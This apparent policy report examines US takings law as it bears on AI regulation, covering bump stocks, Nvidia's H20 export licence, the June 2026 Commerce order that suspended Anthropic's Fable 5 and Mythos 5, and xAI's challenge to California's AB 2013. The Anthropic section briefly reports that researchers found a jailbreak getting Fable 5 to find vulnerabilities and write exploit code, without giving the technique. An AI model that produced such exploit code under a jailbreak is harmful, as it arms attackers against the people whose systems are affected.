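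On August 27, 2026, the Federal Circuit dismissed an early appeal in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) because claims were still pending in the lower court, so the case had no final judgment by that date. A victory for the bump stock owners would have limited value as a precedent for AI companies, because the owners can now argue that their bump stocks were legal all along and that ATF made a mistake. If Congress passed a valid law banning a product that had been legal, a court would have to decide whether the product's danger excuses the government from paying. Another federal trial court has found no taking in a state's ban on bump stocks, according to *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026).

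When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted the ones people already lawfully owned. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims believes Congress did this partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The evidence it cites is mostly general complaints about how federal agents enforced gun laws, so the motive is uncertain. Still, the example shows how grandfathering can prevent takings claims.

### Why a permit is usually not property

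Companies often invest relying on a government permit. If the government later withdraws the permit, they usually get no compensation, even if the investment becomes nearly worthless.

ATF revoked Mitchell Arms' permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia, and in 1993 the Federal Circuit held that this was not a taking. The company owned the rifles, but its chance to sell them in the United States came from the permits, not from owning them. The court took the same view of import permits in *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), when it rejected a constitutional challenge from importers who had lost their permits after the United States embargoed Chinese arms.

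In *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004), a company had spent tens of millions of dollars on a large trawler to catch Atlantic herring and mackerel, and had obtained federal permits for it. Congress then cancelled the permits and barred ships of that size from the fishery. A trial court awarded the company compensation, but the Federal Circuit reversed. The court reasoned that the company still had its ship, and that owning a ship had never included a right to fish in waters where Congress had already claimed control over fishing.

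A licence can sometimes come closer to property. In *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026), Ligado says that the Defense Department uses the airwaves covered by its radio licence and failed to cooperate with Ligado's plans. Cole (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Punts On Ligado's $40B Spectrum Takings Claim*, puts the claim at nearly $40 billion. The trial court thought that the licence might be property against the Defense Department, though not against Congress or the agency that issued it. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside and asked for a closer analysis of whether Ligado could sell the licence and exclude others from the airwaves, and of how tightly the government controls the field. It left open whether a very large investment can help turn an expectation into a property right.

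If Congress created a licence for releasing powerful AI models and kept the power to revoke it, a developer that lost its licence would probably have a weak takings claim. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to under such a scheme and when that entitlement begins. Without that definition, a developer could argue that its spending on training had already given it a right to release the model.

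### Three possible AI rules

Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model, and Congress then learns that the model is dangerous. Congress could seize the developer's chips, ban the model's release or order the developer to delete it.

The government would almost certainly have to pay for chips it seized. They are the developer's ordinary property, and *Horne* requires payment for seized goods, so a court would not need to consider *Lucas* or *Penn Central*. The main exception would be chips that the owner had imported or used illegally, which governments can confiscate without paying. The payment would cover the chips' market value but not the profit from the model that ran on them. In the worked example from the start of the report, the government would owe about $6.5 billion for compute that had cost the developer $10.0 billion.

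A developer that rents its computing capacity might have no takings claim if the government seized the cloud company's chips. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government took over airport security, and a company called Huntleigh lost its security contracts. The Federal Circuit accepted that the contracts were property but found no taking, because the new law was aimed at the airlines' responsibility for security and not at Huntleigh's contracts. The government could similarly argue that it was seizing the chips and not the developer's rental contract.

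The government would probably owe no compensation for a ban on release. The developer seems to have property in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers mainly protect them as trade secrets, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. But a release ban leaves the weights with the developer, who may still be able to use them internally. In the worked example, the ban removed 75% of the model's value, the same proportion that Mugler lost on his brewery and not enough to qualify as a taking under *Lucas*.

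Under *Penn Central*, the two sides would first argue about how to measure the loss. The developer would point to its 75% loss on the model, while the government would point to the loss of only about 25% across all the developer's assets in the example. The Supreme Court favoured the wider view in *Penn Central*, where it refused to consider the air rights above the terminal separately from the rest of the site. Expectations would also count against a developer that had warned the public about the danger or asked for regulation. The character of the government's action would favour the government too, because the ban would prevent harm without giving the government anything to use. The developer would have a better argument if the ban covered its model but not similar ones from rivals.

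Customers who had built products on the model would probably do even worse, because they would have lost access to somebody else's property.

An order to delete the weights would create a much higher risk that the government would have to pay compensation. It resembles the bump-stock rule, since the developer would have to destroy something it owned or face penalties. The government could reply that weights are information, and that only physical things can be physically seized. The Federal Circuit declined to decide a similar question about the airwaves in *Ligado*. If the government won that argument, the developer could still rely on *Lucas*, because a deleted model is worth nothing to it. But it would have to persuade the court that *Lucas* covers more than land, as the Court of Federal Claims believes and Judge Wallach doubts.

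The government's best defence of a deletion order would be that the model is dangerous. Musser notes that governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and that states have had more freedom when they protect public health. Those exceptions might cover a model that is already helping an attacker, but it is much less clear that they cover one that might do so in the future.

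Congress could make takings claims harder to win by legislating before developers train their models. The bump-stock owners lost in 2021 because a specific ban was already in force when they acquired the devices. The Federal Circuit distinguished that ban, which defined machine guns by how they operate, from broad laws that merely authorise an agency to regulate later. On this reasoning, a law banning models with a defined and testable ability would weaken claims over any model trained after it passed, but a law that only told an agency to deal with dangerous AI might not.

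These results don't match the economic case for compensation very well. A developer that had known about the danger for years could still collect the full value of its seized chips, while one whose safe model was banned by mistake would probably get nothing.

### The proposal to take half of AI companies' stock

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of major AI companies. He argued that the companies had built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should share in the wealth. He called the measure a one-time tax.

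Law professor Ilya Somin argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that Sanders' plan to take half the stock of AI companies would plainly be a taking, because stock is private property and the owners would lose it to the government. He argued that taking only half makes no difference, since the Supreme Court has found a taking even where New York required a landlord to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. He also rejected calling the plan a tax, because Sanders wanted the government to gain control of the companies, and because the same label would let the government take over a house and call it a tax payable in land rights.

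Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear. An ordinary cash tax would be harder to challenge, because courts don't normally treat even large taxes as takings. His argument is strongest where the plan transfers ownership and voting power. The Takings Clause would still allow the government to buy the shares at a fair price, but then the public would pay for the wealth that Sanders wanted the companies to give up.

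If the government took half the stock of a $1 trillion AI company without payment, it would, on Somin's view, owe the shareholders $500 billion. A safety ban on releasing the company's best model might also halve the share price, but the shareholders would probably get nothing. Somin thinks restricting dangerous uses of AI is the right approach. He also warns that a government could use regulatory pressure or subsidies to obtain shares, as he says the Trump administration did with the chip maker Intel. He thinks this is also open to legal challenge, but less obviously unconstitutional than outright confiscation.

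## Nvidia's H20 chips and the 2025 export licence

Nvidia lost most of the market for its H20 chip in April 2025. The US government did not compensate the company, exempt chips it had already made or give it time to sell them. Nvidia would probably have had a weak takings claim, because permission to export is rarely property. It sought a political solution instead, and by August it had regained some of its permission to export.

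The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI processors to China since 2022. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that came as close as possible to the US limits. In October 2023 the government tightened the limits enough to cover the first of these chips, the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

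The H20 was slower than Nvidia's unrestricted chips at training models but was competitive with some of them at inference, which means running a trained model for users. In early 2025, cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more H20s to meet the demand.

On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) or its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department usually imposes such a requirement through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The department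 also restricted the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

### The dispute over security

The government said it worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Large AI systems use thousands of chips, which lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A chip with a modest processor and fast connections can therefore be more useful in a large group than its processing speed suggests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supported the restriction, wrote that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. It thought the installation very likely broke existing US controls on supercomputers.

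Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of a market he valued at $50 billion a year. Nvidia had also argued that more controls could erode US competitiveness, according to NBC Miami. There was some evidence for the worry about Chinese rivals. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 with a feature that made it run better on Chinese chips. Gordon also thought that Huawei and other Chinese chip makers might soon offer better products than Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

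Huang's argument depends on China continuing to rely on American chips if it can buy them. When Washington later allowed sales, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying, which suggests that it wanted its own chip industry either way. But the April rule had already shown how suddenly the supply could stop, and may have strengthened Beijing's resolve. The control's immediate effect is easier to defend, because Chinese developers could not use the H20s that stayed out of China, and the United States can't recall a chip once it has been delivered.

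### What the rule cost Nvidia

Nvidia published several figures for the effect of the rule. They measure different things, and some of them overlap.

| Figure | Billions of dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charge forecast in April 2025 | 5.5 | Expected loss on H20 stock and on supplies Nvidia had promised to buy |
| Charge taken in May 2025 | 4.5 | The same loss, after Nvidia found other uses for some materials |
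| Sales before April 9 | 4.6 | H20 revenue that Nvidia earned that quarter before the rule |
| Sales blocked that quarter | 2.5 | H20 revenue that Nvidia could not earn by April 27 |
| Sales lost the next quarter | 8.0 | Nvidia's estimate of the H20 revenue missing from its forecast |

The charge fell from $5.5 billion to $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused about $1 billion of materials (Sternlicht, 2025, *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities*). The other figures come from Nvidia's quarterly results, published in May (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia earned the $4.6 billion from H20 sales in about ten weeks, which shows how well the chip was selling.

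Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate Nvidia's loss, because it would count the cost of making the unsold chips twice. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $3,000 to make and a Chinese buyer would pay $10,000 for it. If Nvidia has already made the chip and nobody else wants it, the rule costs Nvidia $10,000, made up of the $3,000 it spent and the $7,000 profit it expected. Nvidia would record a $3,000 charge and lose $10,000 in revenue, which add up to $13,000.

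If Nvidia hasn't started making the chip, the rule costs it at most $7,000, because it can still avoid spending the $3,000. It may lose much less, because the factory can make a different chip for another customer. Nvidia cited shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, so it could probably use much of the capacity freed from the H20. Only the chips and supplies behind the $4.5 billion charge were stranded assets. The $8.0 billion was mostly sales that Nvidia had hoped to make.

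The charge also reduced Nvidia's tax bill, so shareholders did not bear all of it. The company's adjusted results with and without the charge imply a tax reduction of about $0.8 billion, which means the tax system absorbed roughly 18% of the loss, although nobody had decided to compensate Nvidia. Nvidia's pay plan also protected its executives. According to The Energy Mag, it automatically lowered their top revenue goal for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the new controls. Revenue reached $215.9 billion, so they would have met the original goal anyway.

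### Why a chip just under the limit is so exposed

Suppose the legal limit on some measure of chip performance is 100. One company sells a chip that scores 99 and another sells one that scores 80. If the government lowers the limit to 90, only the first company loses its sales in the restricted market. The second company is safer, but its chip sells for less from the start because it is worse.

A chip designed to stay within export limits is also hard to sell elsewhere, because it has been deliberately weakened and customers who can legally buy something better usually will. Matthew Bryson, an analyst who covers Nvidia, told Sternlicht that the H20's technology would never have existed without the export rules. The chip had one main market, and Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia could not reduce its performance any further to satisfy the new rule, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B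 Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy*.

The limit is also more likely to move when companies design up to it. If officials set a limit to keep a certain ability out of China, and a chip just below it provides much of that ability, they have a reason to lower the limit. They had done this with the A800 and H800. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, publicly warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, she would control the new chip too.

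Nvidia's best reply is that it could not have predicted this particular change. It had sold the H20 for more than a year with the previous administration's approval, as the company said on its May 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift. The new requirement also turned on memory and interconnect bandwidth, while the H20's designers had mainly held down its processing power. But Nvidia didn't need to know which measure the government would choose. It only needed to know that a chip designed to keep selling AI hardware to China might be next, and after 2023 that was fairly obvious. (The government's approval did not promise that the rule would stay the same, just as ATF's letters did not protect the owners of bump stocks.)

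Making the H20 may still have been a sensible gamble, because ten weeks of sales brought in slightly more revenue than the whole charge. But if Nvidia had expected the government to cover the charge, it would have had a reason to hold even more stock. This is the moral hazard Kaplow describes, and it makes the case for compensating Nvidia weak.

Nvidia also complained on the May call that it had received no grace period to sell its inventory. A grace period would have saved it much of the $4.5 billion, but only by letting the chips go to the buyers the rule was meant to stop. Delaying an export control does more damage than delaying many other rules, because chips sold during the delay keep working for years afterwards, and buyers who know the deadline can order extra.

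### The reversal and its price

Huang spent the following months arguing for access to the Chinese market. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a truce in its trade war with China. The administration granted licences in August, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Fortune (2025) reported that only a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received them by late that month.

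The government expected 15% of the revenue in return. This was the reverse of compensation, because the company that had lost from the rule would pay the state to relax it. The government never published a regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia warned investors that a request for it could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. The legal risk was real because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

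The deal also weakened the government's security argument, because taking a share of the price did not make the H20 any safer to sell to China in August than it had been in April, when the government restricted it. The government may have decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought, or that a trade truce was worth the risk. But a government that can restrict a product and then sell permission to export it has a reason to impose unnecessary restrictions.

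Chinese officials then did much of what the US rule had been meant to do by urging companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. They also questioned whether the chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political tensions eased, but they came to about $50 million.

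Later in 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The administration eased its licensing policy in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This time the government collected its share through a 25% tariff. Nvidia pays it when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for an inspection that the licences require. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not managed to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

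Beijing restricted imports of the H200 too. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume.

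The US government was tightening its rules again at the same time. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and added licence requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The new rules are also meant to limit remote access to advanced chips, ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

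### How much Nvidia got back

In its next results, in August, Nvidia (2025) reported reversing $180 million of the $4.5 billion charge, or about 4%, after selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. The sale needed no change in the rule, and Nvidia made it within two months of saying that the chip had no market outside China. The accounts therefore don't support the conclusion that Nvidia lost $4.5 billion to the rule and won much of it back by lobbying.

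The H20 licences had brought in only about $60 million in revenue by January 2026. Even if all the chips sold came from the written-down stock, the disclosed sales would account for about 5% of it. Nvidia recovered far more by reusing materials and paying less tax than by persuading the government to reverse its decision.

The $650 million sale also suggests that the charge understated what the stranded chips would have been worth in China. If $180 million was the full cost of the chips in that sale, Nvidia sold them for about 3.6 times their cost.

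Lobbying did more for Nvidia's future sales. The company's H200 revenue in late 2026 probably depended on it, but that revenue lasted only a few months and came from different chips, which Nvidia had to pay to make. A smaller company would have struggled to get even that, since few chief executives can make their case directly to the president.

Easing US export restrictions also exposed Nvidia to a new loss. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, the company took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 stock and purchase commitments. The US government had allowed some of the sales by then, but China would not let enough of the chips in.

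## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either model. The effect was wider than that of the H20 rule, which stopped sales of a chip to China.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

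At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could still serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

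Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter of June 26 let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and covered both their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the restriction on Fable 5 until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1. After the formal controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

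### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and is reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon and presented the export control as a last resort.

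Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It later reported that every model it had tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

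Anthropic's argument about the specific technique is stronger than the government's. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but others could repeat them on models already on sale. The government had a better reason to worry about the next jailbreak. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. That worry would justify asking for stronger safeguards, but it is harder to see why it required a shutdown on a Friday evening over a result that older models could match.

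Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the new restriction. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month. This suggests that officials had a wider concern about such models.

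### Whether remote use of a model is an export

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to publish a draft rule, collect comments or treat other companies the same way. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

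Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for restricting civilian users in countries such as Canada.

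Both powers cover only exports and similar transfers, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as one. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

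The department's record supports the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. It would have had little reason to do so if the department already had that power.

The government has two plausible answers. The first is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a very large number of the model's replies, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The second answer is that some of the model's replies,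 such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular replies.

The department's position was therefore strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all of those affected. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, called the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after Bloomberg published the text, called the legal backing novel and uncertain.

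### Who bore the loss

Anthropic has not said how much it lost from the withdrawal. Mowshowitz puts its total third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $2.3 billion every 18 days. The direct loss was probably a small part of this, because the two models had been on sale for only three days and many customers could go back to an older Claude model. Anthropic could also use the idle chips for other work. Damage to its reputation is harder to estimate, but foreign companies choosing a supplier that summer had a new reason to prefer one whose government had never shut down its product.

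Some subscribers had just paid for a more expensive plan to get Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 if they cancelled by June 20, but the site marked the report as only partly confirmed. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use it within their normal plans for up to half of their weekly allowance. Anthropic extended this offer from July 7 to July 12 (Android Authority, 2026), though this may have been ordinary marketing.

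Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find every internal tool that called either model, switch it to another model, and check whether the replacement met their own policies and their promises to clients. Even companies with only American staff had to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation. Defenders who had been using the models to find flaws in their own code also lost access, so the order may have reduced security somewhat in the short run.

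A few days' notice might have prevented some of this. Anthropic could have used the time to build a nationality check and kept serving Americans. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, an attacker could have used those days too. (Developers and their customers now have a good reason to build such checks in advance.)

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, DC.

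Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement during the case, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind in AI may not be able to catch up. It argued that the order exceeded what the export statutes allow. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Anthropic did not join the suit.

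The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported. Courts normally dismiss a request to cancel an order that the government has already withdrawn, unless there is a real prospect that the government will reimpose it. Legion could point out that Lutnick's letter of June 26 expressly reserved the right to change the restrictions again.

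Legion does not appear to have asked for money. Anthropic did not ask for any in its statements of June 12 and June 30, and there is no public sign that the government paid anyone. Anthropic paid the refunds, so a company hurt by the order also covered part of its customers' losses.

### Cancelling an order and being paid for it

A company in Legion's position can sue to regain access or to be paid for its loss. It can ask an ordinary federal court to cancel the order, arguing that the government had no power to issue it. If it wins, it gets its access back but normally receives nothing for the days it lost. Or it can ask the Court of Federal Claims for payment, arguing that the order took its property, lawfully or not. If it wins there, it is paid, but the order can stay in force.

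Proving that the order was unlawful would not prove that it was a taking, because Lutnick may have read "export" too broadly without taking anything that belonged to Legion. But under the Federal Circuit's decision on the eviction ban, an unlawful order can still be a taking, so the government could not avoid payment just by admitting a mistake. The sequence of suits also matters, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has an earlier suit over substantially the same facts pending in another court.

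Legion understandably wanted the order cancelled. Bump stock owners were still arguing about payment more than seven years after ATF's rule, and a small software company that has lost its main tool can't wait that long.

A temporary restriction can be a taking. In *First English* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when a regulation denies an owner all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in effect, even if it later withdraws it. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. An owner under a temporary ban usually has to win under the *Penn Central* balancing test, and a restriction of only 18 days would make that harder.

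Anthropic could answer that losing 18 days hurts the owner of a model more than the owner of land. If a model sells well for 180 days before a better one replaces it, an 18-day shutdown removes 10% of that time, or 20% of the model's earnings if those days were worth twice the average. That is still far below the 75% that Peter Mugler lost on his brewery without compensation. The government would also say that its order covered only foreign users. If they accounted for half of sales, it would accept responsibility for half of the loss and blame the rest on Anthropic's inability to check nationality. Anthropic would reply that it had no other way to comply within 90 minutes.

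Anthropic would also have to show what property the government had taken. Anthropic kept the weights, and permission to export rarely counts as property. Its best argument would be that the government singled it out over an ability that rival models shared. That might help under *Penn Central*, but probably wouldn't make up for such a small loss.

Legion would have an even harder case, because the government directed its order at Anthropic, not at Legion's contract. Huntleigh lost its claim over airport security for a similar reason. This leaves a gap in the law for customers, who may suffer the most in proportion to their size but are the least likely to win compensation in court.

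### What Anthropic gave to end the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers still faced minor disruption after the models came back.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

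Anthropic's own list was more detailed. The company promised government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, so not all of it was a concession. The company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

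The government had expected Nvidia to pay it 15% of its H20 revenue. Anthropic instead provided computing capacity and staff time, and gave officials a closer role in its releases. These terms have a much clearer connection to safety than a share of revenue. But the government obtained them from one company while that company's main product was off the market, and without a public rule that would bind its rivals. Anthropic itself called for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

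### What Anthropic told investors

In a draft share prospectus that Reuters saw at the start of October, Anthropic described the June shutdown and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said such measures could seriously harm its reputation however they ended. Its warning of possible "material revenue losses" concerned the February events, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk.

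In the October 26 public version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed the return of export controls as a risk and said that officials might apply rules to it selectively. Anthropic also warned, Nolan reports, that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Such protection would shift part of the next loss from customers to Anthropic.

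The government's lawyers will probably quote these warnings if it restricts another Claude model, because a company that predicted a rule can hardly call it a complete surprise. But courts ask what an owner could reasonably expect when it invested, so a warning from October 2026 has little bearing on a claim for the cost of training Fable 5. It counts for more against a claim over a model that Anthropic began training afterwards.

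For Fable 5 itself, the government would do better to cite an AI policy essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The essay, published in the same month as the launch, argued that the government should have the power to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), thought that investors in these companies should have expected the government to intervene. Yet Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. He could say that he had expected a law with tests and a hearing, but instead received a letter at the end of a working week.

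A prospectus is also weak evidence of what a company expects. US securities law pushes companies to disclose any serious risk, however unlikely, and Anthropic's prospectus lists risks for about 94 pages. If disclosing a risk were enough to defeat a takings claim, hardly any publicly traded company could win one. The Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for land in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), holding that people who acquire land after a restriction takes effect can still challenge it as a taking. A warning in a prospectus should therefore weaken a claim but not defeat it, and a specific warning about export controls should count for more than a general one about politics.

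The economic argument against compensation is stronger for people who bought shares after reading the prospectus. If they took its warning seriously, they paid less for the shares because of the risk, so compensation after a new shutdown would pay them twice for the same loss. Investors who bought before anyone foresaw export controls on chatbots got no such discount.

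## xAI's claim that California took its trade secrets

The June 2026 order stopped Anthropic from offering two models but left their weights secret. A disclosure rule can instead let a developer keep selling its model but require it to publish information that was valuable because rivals didn't have it. xAI's lawsuit over a California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), is the main test so far of whether a government must pay for that kind of loss in AI. Elon Musk founded xAI to develop the Grok models, and it is now SpaceX's AI business.

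### What developers have to publish

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The topics include who supplied or owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned them.

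The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, four years before it took effect. It exempts a few uses, such as flying aircraft and national defence, but Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it makes no exception for trade secrets. The law also leaves open how detailed a high-level summary has to be, and most of the dispute comes from that gap.

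A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. AI developers depend on trade secrets because other kinds of intellectual property fit their work badly. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, and it can't cover an abstract idea such as a new algorithm. Most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which are hard to describe as a single invention.

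A trade secret, unlike a patent, is lost once it is published. Partial disclosure can also do damage, because knowing how a developer collects its data may help an attacker plant harmful examples in that data. Hattingh argues that the same risk favors disclosure, since outsiders who know the sources can judge how vulnerable a model is to such attacks.

### xAI's two theories

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a short summary of its own, which it said revealed no secrets. It still feared that California would demand more, and in January it asked for an injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies the secrets as the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them.

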